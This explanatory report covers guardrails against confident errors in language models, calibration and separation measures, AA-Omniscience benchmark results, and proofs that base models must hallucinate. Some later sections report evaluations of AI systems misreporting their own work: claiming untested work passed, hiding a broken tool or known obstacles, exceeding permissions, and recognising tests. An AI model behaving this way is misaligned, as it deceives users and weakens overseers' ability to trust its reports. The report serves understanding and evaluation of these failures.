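# How far software guardrails catch an AI model's confident errors

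## What guardrails do and what confidence means

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Guardrails are measures developers put in and around such a model to keep bad output from users. One kind of bad output is a hallucination, a plausible but false statement. A model asked for Albert Einstein's birthday will normally answer 14 March, which is correct. But in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open-source model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

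The wrong dates look just like the right one. The requested format, day and month only, did not allow the models to hedge, although they could have given no date. Models added detail when the format allowed it. When asked for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama produced three different titles, all wrong, and the years 2002, 2005 and 2007. The dissertation dates from 2001.

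A confident error is a false output that shows no sign of doubt. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) proposes using "hallucination" only for confident errors and treating an appropriately hedged wrong answer as a hypothesis. Most writers use "hallucination" for any plausible falsehood. Under either definition, a guardrail that checks facts has to block false outputs and let true ones through.

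### How developers build a model and guard it

Developers build a model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the program adjusts its internal numbers until it predicts the next word well across huge amounts of text, which produces a base model. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that this text carries no labels for true and false. Where a fact is rare, the base model tends to guess. The second stage, post-training, turns the base model into an assistant through instruction tuning, in which the model learns from sample requests paired with good replies, and usually some training on preferences. Four guardrails act at different points.

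An output filter acts last, passing, blocking or flagging the finished answer. Its input is text, often the user's request along with the reply, and its makers tune it to classify that text as acceptable or unacceptable. *Position* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) reviewed three open-source toolkits as they stood that year. Meta's Llama Guard is a language model that sorts requests and replies into categories the operator has written. Nvidia's NeMo compares the user's message with stored examples and follows the conversation script attached to the most similar ones. Guardrails AI checks whether an answer matches a specified format and, if it doesn't, prompts the model to try again. A hallucination detector is a filter built to flag false or unsupported statements.

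Preference training happens before release. People compare answers to the same request and pick the better one. A reward model is then trained to predict their picks, and the developer adjusts the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Because it relies on people's judgments, it optimises for approval, which favours true answers when the judges recognise a falsehood. Kalai and colleagues credit RLHF and related methods with reducing conspiracy theories and common misconceptions in models' answers, though such training can also disturb the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

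In the constitutional method, which is also applied during training, a model takes over much of the judging. Developers write a list of principles, and a model uses it to criticise and revise draft answers, or to rank pairs of answers for a reward model to learn from. The judging model sees the principles and the drafts, and training aims for answers that follow the principles as that model interprets them. A principle can address confident errors directly, such as one OpenAI cites from its Model Spec, the company's published rules for model behaviour. Under that principle, it is better to signal uncertainty or ask for clarification than to give confident information that may be wrong, but it doesn't supply the facts, such as a person's birthday, needed to check an answer.

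Red-teaming tests a model but doesn't itself change it. Human or automated testers try to make the system fail, usually before release and sometimes after it. They see only the answers to the prompts they try, and they look for particular kinds of failure. Developers use the findings to retrain the model or adjust its filters.

### Blocking forbidden content and catching false content

Guardrails can do two jobs. The first is to block forbidden content, such as threats, abuse or private data. Much of the evidence for this is in the text itself, so a classifier trained on enough abuse can recognise more of it. The second is to catch false content, which often can't be identified from the text alone. A wrong date, such as "3 July", contains no suspicious word, so a filter needs a reliable record, a source document or some sign of the model's own uncertainty to detect the error.

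Dong and colleagues list hallucinations and uncertainty among the things a guardrail may have to control, along with hate speech, fairness, privacy and copyright. They leave out accuracy, which they consider a matter for benchmarks and arguably not the guardrail's responsibility, though they concede that the boundary is not clear-cut. The division is awkward because hallucinations, such as a made-up birthday, are also inaccuracies.

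Products mostly use guardrails for the first job. In *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*, Burt, Maietta and Posniewski list the usual components as keyword filters, toxicity detection and limits on what users may ask. They also mention grounding checks, which compare an answer with source material, but consider them technically limited. A company can therefore truthfully say that its chatbot has guardrails even if none of them checks for factual errors.

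### Three kinds of confidence

A trace of uncertainty would help with the second job, but "confidence" can refer to at least three signals.

One measure of confidence is the probability that the model assigns to its answer. A model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole answer. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.95, the product is 0.684. Longer answers tend to have lower probabilities simply because they contain more tokens, so researchers often correct for length. In this example, the correction is to take the cube root, which gives about 0.88. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that this is the only confidence signal that exists by construction.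 Users normally don't see it.

When asked how confident it is, a model generates a statement such as "I am 80% sure" in the same way as the rest of its answer, and nothing forces that percentage to match its token probabilities.

A model also conveys confidence through its tone, using phrases such as "certainly" or "I might be mistaken" that readers take in without asking for a number. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) includes a prompt for scoring this, which tells a model to rate the confidence of a sentence from 0 to 100 by its tone alone, without outside knowledge. "He was born on 3 July" should therefore rate high even if the date is wrong.

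*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared internal and stated confidence in 30 publicly available models from the LLaMA, Mistral and Qwen families. The study used eight classification tasks, where the model picks from a fixed set of options, and compared the probability of the chosen option with the score from 0 to 10 that the model gave its own answer. When averaged within each combination of task, model and prompt, the two measures moved together fairly well, with a correlation of 0.48 (0 means no linear relation, 1 a perfect one). Across individual answers, the average correlation was only 0.135. This is partly because the stated scores bunch together. If a model gives nearly every answer an 8 or a 10, the scores cannot reflect differences between answers.

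That result concerns agreement between two signals, and Zhang and colleagues don't treat the internal one as the truth, since token probabilities can themselves be badly off. The result still matters for filters, which have to judge single answers. It also means that "confident error" needs a qualifier. The wrong birthday was confident in tone, but its token probabilities may have been low, in which case a filter with access to them might have caught it. That sort of filter would miss a false answer with high token probabilities.

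### Calibration

Confidence of any kind is useful only if it bears some relation to being right. Calibration is agreement between the two: of the answers given at 80% confidence, 80% are right. The common measure of how far a model falls short is expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, sort the answers into bins by confidence. In each bin, take the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers, ignoring its sign. Then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of all answers:

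ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − confidence in bin|

Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, of which 70 are right, and another 100 at 60%, of which 60 are right. Confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.20 in the first bin and matches it in the second. Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10. This means confidence and accuracy differ by ten percentage points on average, entirely because the model is overconfident in the first bin.

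One known weakness of the ECE, which Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress, is that it depends on how the analyst draws the bins. If 80 of the 60% answers in the example were right instead, the model would be underconfident by 0.20 in that bin and overconfident by 0.20 in the other, and the ECE would be 0.20. If the analyst then put all 200 answers into a single bin, average confidence and accuracy would both be 75%, and the ECE would drop to zero even though the model had not changed.

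Developers seldom publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in the public reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, although OpenAI had published them for GPT-4 in 2023. They present this as an illustration and acknowledge that they may have missed isolated cases.

### Why calibration is not separation

A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence scores are useless for filtering out errors. For example, a model that is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its wrong answers have the same score as its right ones. A filter based on that score would pass every answer if its cut-off were below 80% and block every answer if it were above.

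The filter depends on separation, the degree to which a score ranks correct answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means chance. For the model that always prints "80%", 100 answers, 80 correct and 20 wrong, give 80 × 20 = 1,600 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5.

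The 200 answers from the first ECE example include 130 correct ones (70 at 90% confidence, 60 at 60%) and 70 wrong ones (30 at 90%, 40 at 60%), which gives 9,100 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 2,800 pairs, and 4,500 pairs are ties, which count as half. The AUROC is therefore (2,800 + 2,250) ÷ 9,100, or about 0.55. This model has the worse calibration of the two but slightly better separation. The mismatch would be far larger for a model that gave 30% confidence to every correct answer and 20% to every wrong one, because its AUROC would be perfect even though its percentages were badly wrong.

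Real systems fall in between. Yona and colleagues collected published AUROCs for factual questions, most of them for models from before 2025, and found that they cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. They then simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and has an AUROC of 0.71. Cutting its error rate to 5% by withholding low-confidence answers meant also withholding 52% of the correct ones, or 390 of the 750 correct answers in every 1,000. With an AUROC of 0.85 the loss was still about 28%, and it fell below 5% only at AUROCs of 0.95 or higher. These figures come from artificial data, and a real model's loss also depends on how its confidence scores are distributed, but a lower AUROC generally means losing more correct answers.

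An experiment on a real model shows a similar trade-off, and some room to improve it. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, under a scoring rule that makes abstention (declining to answer) worthwhile. With the threshold at 0.85, a correct answer earns 0.15 points, a wrong one loses 0.85 and "I don't know" scores zero, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds 85%. The simplest filter used the probability the model gave that its proposed answer was true, adjusted on held-out questions. The researchers then trained a separate selector on 8,000 of the model's answers to predict which were correct. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the selector separated right answers from wrong ones better than the filter did, raising the share of questions answered from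 20.2% to 30.9% and lowering the share of those answers that were wrong from 23.0% to 14.5%.

The gain did not carry over well to NQ-Open, a second set of factual questions, where the selector beat the simple filter but still scored below a system that always abstains. Terven and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train the answering model itself to choose between an answer and "I don't know", but those runs brought no consistent improvement.

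### The dispute over guardrails

Critics regard guardrails as additions to a model that remains unreliable. Burt and colleagues, who work at the firm Luminos.AI, say that making a model perfectly safe is extremely hard, so teams under time pressure add filters to a powerful general-purpose model instead of retraining it. Because the filters run on every exchange, they have to be fast and use little computing power, and filters like that catch only obvious problems. They miss medical or financial guidance that is wrong but sounds plausible. Burt and colleagues think red-teaming also misses most of the risks in ordinary use, because it concentrates on people trying to break the system. In *New white paper* (2024), which announces a longer study, the University of York asks whether the concept of guardrails is over-simplistic and looks to safety engineering for more specific controls. Dong and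 colleagues similarly want a development process like the one for safety-critical software, from specification through to verification. These arguments are about design, and Burt and colleagues do not count the false answers that get through. They also mainly have in mind keyword and toxicity filters, which were not built to check facts.

Others hold that the model itself can improve by learning when to abstain. OpenAI argues that because models can abstain, hallucinations are not inevitable. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with a toy system that never hallucinates, because it answers only from a database of questions and answers or a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know". OpenAI also compares two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini abstained on 1% of them, with 24% right and 75% wrong; gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, with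 22% right and 26% wrong. Had o4-mini abstained at random that often, its correct answers would have dropped to about 12%, so the newer model probably abstained mostly on questions it would have got wrong. Still, more than half of the answers it gave were false. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing the reward for "I don't know" in training directly controls the trade-off between accuracy and fewer hallucinations. Yona and colleagues doubt that abstention can fully solve the problem. They argue that most progress on factual questions has come from models storing more facts, with much less gain in telling what they know from what they don't, and they would rather have a model hedge its uncertain answers than withhold them.

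## Benchmarks: how often current models answer wrongly instead of abstaining

A benchmark can measure whether a model abstains when it should by asking questions with known answers, allowing "I don't know" as a response, and counting right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. The models tested are usually finished products, so their wrong answers are ones that remain after post-training. On one such benchmark, AA-Omniscience, a leading model answered more than a third of the questions wrongly in April 2026, while another answered fewer than one in twenty wrongly that November.

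### How AA-Omniscience works

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched the benchmark in November 2025. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) describes a set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Many of the subjects are practical, such as taxation, public policy and Python data libraries. A language model wrote the questions from academic and industry sources. The company published 600 of them for developers and kept the rest private.

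Models must answer without web search, using only knowledge stored in training. Artificial Analysis argues that this knowledge matters even when a model can search, because the model needs it to choose the right search terms. If a programmer asks about MCP (Model Context Protocol) and the model interprets it as "Multi Client Persistence", it will search for the wrong thing.

The main result is a net score, the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly. Abstentions count as zero, and the score runs from −100 to 100. A guess improves the expected score only if it is more likely to be right than wrong, whereas on a test that scores wrong answers and blanks both as zero, guessing can raise the score but never lower it.

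Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which is easy to misread:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions)

The formula for the hallucination rate leaves out right answers. The rate shows how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one, not how often its answers are false. A model that answers all of 100 questions and gets 99 right has a hallucination rate of 100%, because its only failure was a wrong answer. A model that abstains on every question has a rate of zero but is useless, and Kate Soule, who works on IBM's Granite models, makes the same point about abstention in general. The rate therefore needs to be read alongside accuracy, the share of all questions that the model gets right.

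### From guessing to abstaining

In the first results, only Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and xAI's Grok 4 had a net score above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8 and had a hallucination rate of 48%, which together imply that it got about 36% of the questions right and 31% wrong. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 26% or 28% (the announcement gives both). GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were among the most accurate models, but their hallucination rates were more than three times as high as Haiku's.

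By 24 April 2026 accuracy had risen, and the results page of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* listed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the most accurate model, at 57%. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was only 20, so it answered 57 − 20 = 37% of the questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the 43% of questions it did not get right, was 37 ÷ 43, or about 86%. Artificial Analysis rounds its figures, so the exact rate could be from 83% to 89%. Only about 6% of the questions ended in an abstention or a partial answer.

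Some models guessed less that month. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was slightly less accurate than GPT-5.5 but had the highest net score, 33, which means it was wrong on at most 23% of the questions. Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, 17%. Its net score was not among the top three, the lowest of which was 20, so it answered at most about 32% of the questions correctly, far fewer than the other two models.

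In the standings of 1 November 2026, one model combined high accuracy with a low hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) ranks Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first, with a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. The other figures follow from these two. If *a* is the percentage right and *w* the percentage wrong, then

a − w = 54 and w = 0.11 × (100 − a)

Substituting the second equation into the first gives 1.11a = 65, so Gemini 4 Carbon answered about 58.6% of questions correctly (*a*) and about 4.6% wrongly (*w*). Its accuracy was almost the same as GPT-5.5's in April, but it gave about one-eighth as many wrong answers. It abstained or gave a partial answer on the remaining 37%.

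The two results are not directly comparable, because Artificial Analysis changed the question set in October 2026. Version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on it than on version 1. That probably makes the gap between the two models look smaller than it is. If version 1.1 had dropped 10 of every 100 questions, and GPT-5.5 had answered all of those correctly, the model would be left with 47 right and 37 wrong answers out of 90 questions. Its accuracy would fall to 52% and its net score to 11, but its hallucination rate would still be 86%, because that rate excludes correct answers.

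A fairer comparison uses two models tested on version 1.1. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model in November, with 68% of the questions right and a net score of 46. It was therefore wrong on 22% of them, with a hallucination rate of about 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon got about 9 fewer questions in every 100 right, but also about 17 fewer wrong. Which model is preferable depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The net score gives right and wrong answers equal weight. Claude Fable 5.1 would score higher than Gemini 4 Carbon if a wrong answer counted less than about half as much as a right one.

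| Model | Version and date | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partial | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of full answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 1, November 2025 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 48% | 46% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1, April 2026 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% | 39% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1, November 2026 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1, November 2026 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 7% |

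The last column gives the chance that a full answer is false, which comes closest to what a user would experience. The hallucination rate alone can be misleading. Claude 4.1 Opus had a much lower rate than GPT-5.5, but a larger share of its answers were false because it answered fewer questions correctly.

More caution can still mean fewer right answers. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate in November, 4%. Its net score was at most 46, the third-place score, so it answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly and abstained or gave a partial answer on about half or more. These standings predate GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released later that month.

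### How far to trust the scores

Developers could train their models on the benchmark's public questions, but this probably isn't distorting the results much. Such training would raise scores on the public questions, yet when Artificial Analysis compared them with the private questions across 86 models at the launch of version 1.1, the net scores differed by only 0.2 points on average, with a correlation of 0.991. A few mistakes in the answer key would hardly affect a model that is wrong on 37% of the questions, but they could account for a noticeable part of a 5% error rate.

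The benchmark also doesn't measure separation directly. It records that Gemini 4 Carbon abstained on about 37% of the questions, but not what it would have answered if forced to. Some of those answers may have been right. If the model could have matched Claude Fable 5.1's 68% by always answering, it lost about one in seven of its potential right answers by abstaining. To measure the actual loss, testers would have to ask every question twice, once with abstention allowed and once without.

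Not all the wrong answers are confident errors in the strict sense. The scoring has no category for hedged answers, so a model that writes "I think it was 1987, but I'm not sure" presumably loses a point if the year is wrong, just as it would for a flat assertion. Anyone who agrees with Yona and colleagues that a hedged error is only a hypothesis would want to count hedged and unhedged errors separately.

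### The SimpleQA comparison

OpenAI's SimpleQA results show the same contrast between o4-mini and the more cautious gpt-5-thinking-mini. Ranked by accuracy alone, o4-mini comes first, by only two percentage points. Under AA-Omniscience's formulas, o4-mini would have a net score of −51 and a hallucination rate of 99%, compared with −4 and 33% for gpt-5-thinking-mini.

Other models from the same company do not necessarily share this caution. GPT-5 was among the models with high hallucination rates when AA-Omniscience launched, and GPT-5.5 still had a high rate in April 2026. The figures can't be compared directly because the tests and model sizes differ, but there is no sign in them that OpenAI's larger models had become as ready to abstain as the small one.

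Reasoning before answering has not consistently led models to abstain more. When OpenAI launched SimpleQA in 2024, two early reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, declined to answer more often than GPT-4o and its smaller version. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* suggests that they may have used the extra reasoning to recognise what they didn't know. But o4-mini, a later reasoning model, hardly ever abstained. Reasoning may allow a model to notice a gap in its knowledge without making it abstain.

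### The missing figures on stated confidence

Abstention is a yes-or-no decision, so we can learn little from it about the confidence percentages a model would state if asked. About 61% of GPT-5.5's full answers on AA-Omniscience were right. Its net score would have been 20 whether it had labeled every one of them "60% sure", which would have been almost perfectly calibrated on average, or "95% sure", which would have been badly overconfident.

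Developers could fill this gap with existing tests such as SimpleQA, which OpenAI presented in 2024 to measure calibration as well as accuracy. But Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no published calibration results for GPT-5.5 or the other recent models they checked. The public evidence on whether current models answer is therefore much better than the evidence on how well the confidence they state matches their accuracy, and an abstention score can't replace a calibration score.

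### Errors that users reported

OpenAI also tests factual accuracy in conversations closer to ordinary chatbot use than questions about trivia or professional facts. It takes ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models flagged a factual error, removes identifying details and gives the conversations to a new model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, the safety document OpenAI published with that model in September 2026, uses two measures: the share of responses with any factual error and the share that repeat the specific error the user flagged.

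GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was much less likely to repeat errors that had been flagged. The improvement was largest at the settings where the model answers fastest and reasons least. OpenAI chose the test conversations because they are prone to hallucination, and it warns that the error rates are much higher than in everyday use.

The choice of conversations also affects the comparison between models. If a test consists of one model's known failures, a second model with the same overall error rate will tend to do better on it because it fails on different conversations. OpenAI acknowledges a similar effect in the card's jailbreak tests, where older models score low partly because the prompts were designed to defeat them. The first hallucination measure reduces the effect somewhat, since a new model still fails if it avoids the flagged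 error but makes another. How much the effect matters for GPT-5.6 Sol depends on how many of the flagged conversations came from that model.

A more basic limit is that users can flag only the errors they notice. If a user believes an invented date, that error never enters the collection, so the test provides little evidence about errors convincing enough to go unnoticed.

Error rates look much lower when prompts aren't chosen for difficulty. Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%* reports figures from the system card for GPT-5.2, an earlier model, on prompts meant to resemble real ChatGPT conversations. About 0.8% of its claims were incorrect, and 5.8% of its responses had at least one major error. GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5, at 1.5% and 8.8% compared with 1.1% and 7.3%. These are OpenAI's own measurements, reported second-hand, and an AI model did the grading. They are still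 a useful comparison with AA-Omniscience, whose questions are deliberately hard, because a model can get a third of such questions wrong and still make few false claims in ordinary conversation.

### False reports about the model's own work

Models increasingly carry out tasks, such as writing and testing software, and then report what they did. These reports can also be false, as when a model writes that all tests passed but never ran them. Unlike a wrong answer about someone's birthday, this kind of error often leaves evidence in the session record. A checker with access to that record can compare it with the report, but the user may see only the report.

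The GPT-6 Astra card includes two tests of this behaviour. In the first, models work on coding tasks that OpenAI selected because they tend to provoke dishonest reports. A model fails if its final message is misleading about what it completed or checked, which tools it had, or whether work is still running in the background. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate was four times GPT-6 Astra's. In the second, the model gets a task that would normally need a web search, but the search tool doesn't work. The model fails if it doesn't acknowledge this in its final message. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate was ten times GPT-6 Astra's.

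The ratios show a clear improvement on these tests, but users can't infer from them how often to expect a false report, since OpenAI says the rates in the coding test don't match those in production. OpenAI also ran both tests without the standard instructions that its products give the model to discourage such deception, so the results are for the trained model without one of its usual guardrails.

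*Honesty & Hallucinations*, by hugobowne, summarises Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic tested the model for factual hallucinations separately from "input hallucinations", and also tested whether it resists false premises and pressure to give in. According to the summary, Mythos Preview did better than earlier Claude models on nearly every measure of honesty. Separate hallucination tests make sense because a model could improve at recalling facts and still misdescribe its input.

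The improvement in reporting did not continue in OpenAI's next models. In September 2026 the company shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had shown more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor in internal tests. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, writes that the model did not accurately disclose its actions in some tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it fell short both in how it reported its work to users and in staying within the scope of its permissions, so misreporting was only part of the reason for the decision.

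OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November, includes a test for "blocker deception", in which a model leaves known obstacles out of its report. For example, a model that cannot open one of three files might analyse the other two and present the result as complete. Every sentence in such a report could be true even though the report is misleading, so a filter that checks sentences one by one could pass it.

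GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol were both more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles, according to the overview of their card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. They performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of the other alignment tests. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI is investigating the cause of the omissions. The card also notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes good results harder to interpret but is not a reason to dismiss bad ones.

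This behaviour is hard to track over time because the tests change. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a card from 7 October, already reports blocker deception in place of the coding test in the September card for GPT-6 Astra. A fourfold improvement on one test and a decline on another can both be real, but they can't be combined into a single trend.

### Which guardrail made the difference

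These results don't show which guardrail is responsible. Gemini 4 Carbon may abstain more than Claude Fable 5.1 because of its preference training, a reward for saying "I don't know", instructions added after training or something else. Developers rarely publish enough about their training for readers to tell which. OpenAI says its alignment improvements for GPT-6 Astra range from the composition of the pretraining data to the way it graded answers during reinforcement learning. When so much changes between two models, we can't attribute a lower error rate to any one measure.

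Artificial Analysis found in 2025 that larger models tended to be more accurate but were not always more reliable. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, with a hallucination rate of 51%, had a better net score than larger versions of Kimi K2, a Chinese model, because it guessed less. Greater size may therefore explain a gain in accuracy, but not a gain in abstention.

To measure a guardrail's effect, testers have to run the same model with and without it. OpenAI does this elsewhere in the GPT-6 Astra card, in simulated office tasks where a written policy tells the model when to ask the user for approval. The policy cut the rate of unintended outcomes, such as unauthorised purchases or data leaks, much more for GPT-5.6 Sol (from 18.8% to 8.0%) than for GPT-6 Astra (from 3.4% to 3.0%). These figures cover actions, not false statements. The card's section on hallucinations compares different models, so it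 can't show how much any one guardrail contributes.

### Search and long tasks

Closed-book scores are also weak evidence of how a model performs with web search. Searching could correct many of GPT-5.5's wrong answers if the model searches when it needs to and finds a reliable source. But a model that doesn't detect gaps in its knowledge may answer without searching, and one that does search can still misread the page. The broken-search test measures only whether the model reports that the tool failed.

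On long tasks, a false statement can be buried in work that is otherwise good. Artificial Analysis runs a legal benchmark with the company Harvey that penalizes such errors. It has 120 private tasks from 24 areas of legal practice, and a panel of three judges grades each document a model writes against a list of criteria. Since version 1.1, the benchmark has also checked each document against the task's source material. A document that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every criterion.

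## Proofs about unavoidable errors and perfect filters

Benchmarks measure how often particular models answer wrongly, but they can't show whether better engineering could remove the remaining errors. Researchers have tried to answer that question with proofs about base models, how tests are scored, and the filters that inspect finished answers.

### Why a base model makes errors

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove that a base model will get some facts wrong even if every sentence in its training data is true. The article is the journal version of the 2025 preprint with the birthday example.

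Their proof compares generating a text with judging whether a given text is valid. Any language model can act as a judge, because it gives every text a probability and we can call a text valid when that probability is above a cut-off. If the model judges badly, it must also generate errors:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V| ÷ |E| − δ

- V is the set of plausible texts that are valid, E is the set of plausible texts that contain an error, and |V| and |E| are the numbers of texts in each.
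- err is the probability that a text generated by the model belongs to E.
- err_iiv is the model's error rate on the "Is it valid?" test. Half of the test consists of valid texts from the same source as the training data, and the other half of random picks from E. The model accepts a text as valid if it gives it a probability above 1 ÷ |E|.
- δ (delta) measures miscalibration. Among all the texts above the cut-off, it is the gap between their share of the model's output and their share of real text.

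The proof separately considers the two possible mistakes on the test, which are accepting false texts and rejecting valid ones. Each false text makes up 1 ÷ (2|E|) of the test. If it is accepted, the model gives it a probability above the cut-off of 1 ÷ |E|, and so generates it more than twice as often as the test contains it. If rejected valid texts make up 10% of the test, they make up 20% of real text, since only half of the test is real. When δ is small, about 20% of the model's own output also lies below the cut-off. Each valid text there has a probability of at most 1 ÷ |E|, so together they account for very little of the model's output, at most |V| ÷ |E|, and the rest of the 20% must be errors.

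The bound is nearly exact when a model has to guess a birthday that its training data never mention. Of the 365 possible dates, one is valid and 364 are errors. The model has no information about which is valid, so it gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is just below the cut-off of 1/364, so it rejects them all. Its only mistake is rejecting the true date, which makes up half of the test, so err_iiv is 0.5. No date is above the cut-off, so δ is zero. The bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and a random date is wrong 364 times out of 365, also 99.7%.

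Now suppose the model always answers "I don't know", while real text always gives the date. The valid set has two members, the true date and the abstention. The model still rejects the true date, so err_iiv is still 0.5, but the abstention makes up all of its output and none of the real text, so δ is 1. The bound becomes 1 − 2/364 − 1, which is negative and so doesn't constrain the error rate. A model can therefore avoid the theorem's lower bound on errors by abstaining, but it then no longer imitates its training data. The OpenAI preprint accordingly has a passage headed "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models".

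Base models tend to have a small δ because pretraining rewards them for giving real text a high probability. If the texts above the cut-off had too much or too little probability in total, rescaling their probabilities would improve the training score, so a model that has reached the best score it can should have a δ near zero. A small δ is a weaker property than a low ECE because it concerns only one cut-off. Even a model that had learned nothing about language and gave every text the same probability would have a δ of zero.

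### Facts that appear once

For a large set of unrelated facts, Kalai and colleagues replace err_iiv with the singleton rate, which a developer could in principle calculate. It is the number of questions whose answers appear exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples. If 100 examples mention 20 people's birthdays once each and 8 people's birthdays ten times each, the singleton rate is 20 ÷ 100, or 20%.

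The model could memorise all 20 of those one-off birthdays. We can use their share of the data to estimate how often missing birthdays will come up, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the mentions in a large sample concern people who appear only once, about a fifth of further mentions will concern people who don't appear in the sample at all. A calibrated model has to guess their birthdays, and nearly every guess will be wrong. So if 20% of birthday facts appear once in training, we should expect a base model to be wrong on at least about 20% of all birthday facts.

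The exact statement subtracts some corrections. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2 ÷ |E| − (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N − δ

where sr is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples and |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any of the questions, here 364. With a billion examples and δ at zero, a singleton rate of 20% gives a bound of 18.9%. With a million examples it gives only 7.7%, so the rule of thumb needs a lot of data. Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated model can keep its error rate to roughly the singleton rate, which means that nobody could prove a much higher bound under the same assumptions.

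Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved the first version of this result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. They considered statements such as who ate what for lunch, where, when and why. If half of such facts appeared only once in the training data, a calibrated model should get about half of these statements wrong. Their setting was narrower, with no prompts, no abstentions and at most one fact per document. They also assumed that the facts missing from the data were, on average, equally likely to be true.

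Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for errors on facts that appear several times in the training data or that follow from rules, such as sums. Invented references are therefore puzzling, because a published article usually appears in several places, including its author's CV and various indexes. They suggest that such errors have other causes, such as a model's limited capacity, and that looking facts up in a database would help even if the database contained nothing beyond the training data. They also note that in many large collections the share of entries that appear only once stays constant as the collection grows, so more training data alone may not be enough to prevent errors on facts that appear only once.

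A model can also fail when the data are sufficient but it can't represent the pattern. In the preprint, OpenAI reports that DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 each of the ten times it was asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", which has only one. Language models read tokens, not letters, but DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled the word out and got it right. An older type of model, which predicted each word from the two before it, could not do better than chance on some grammar. "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" both end in "out of", so the model gives "her mind" the same probability after each. If the two sentences are equally common and the only choices are "her mind" and "his mind", it is wrong half the time.

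### Why guessing survives post-training

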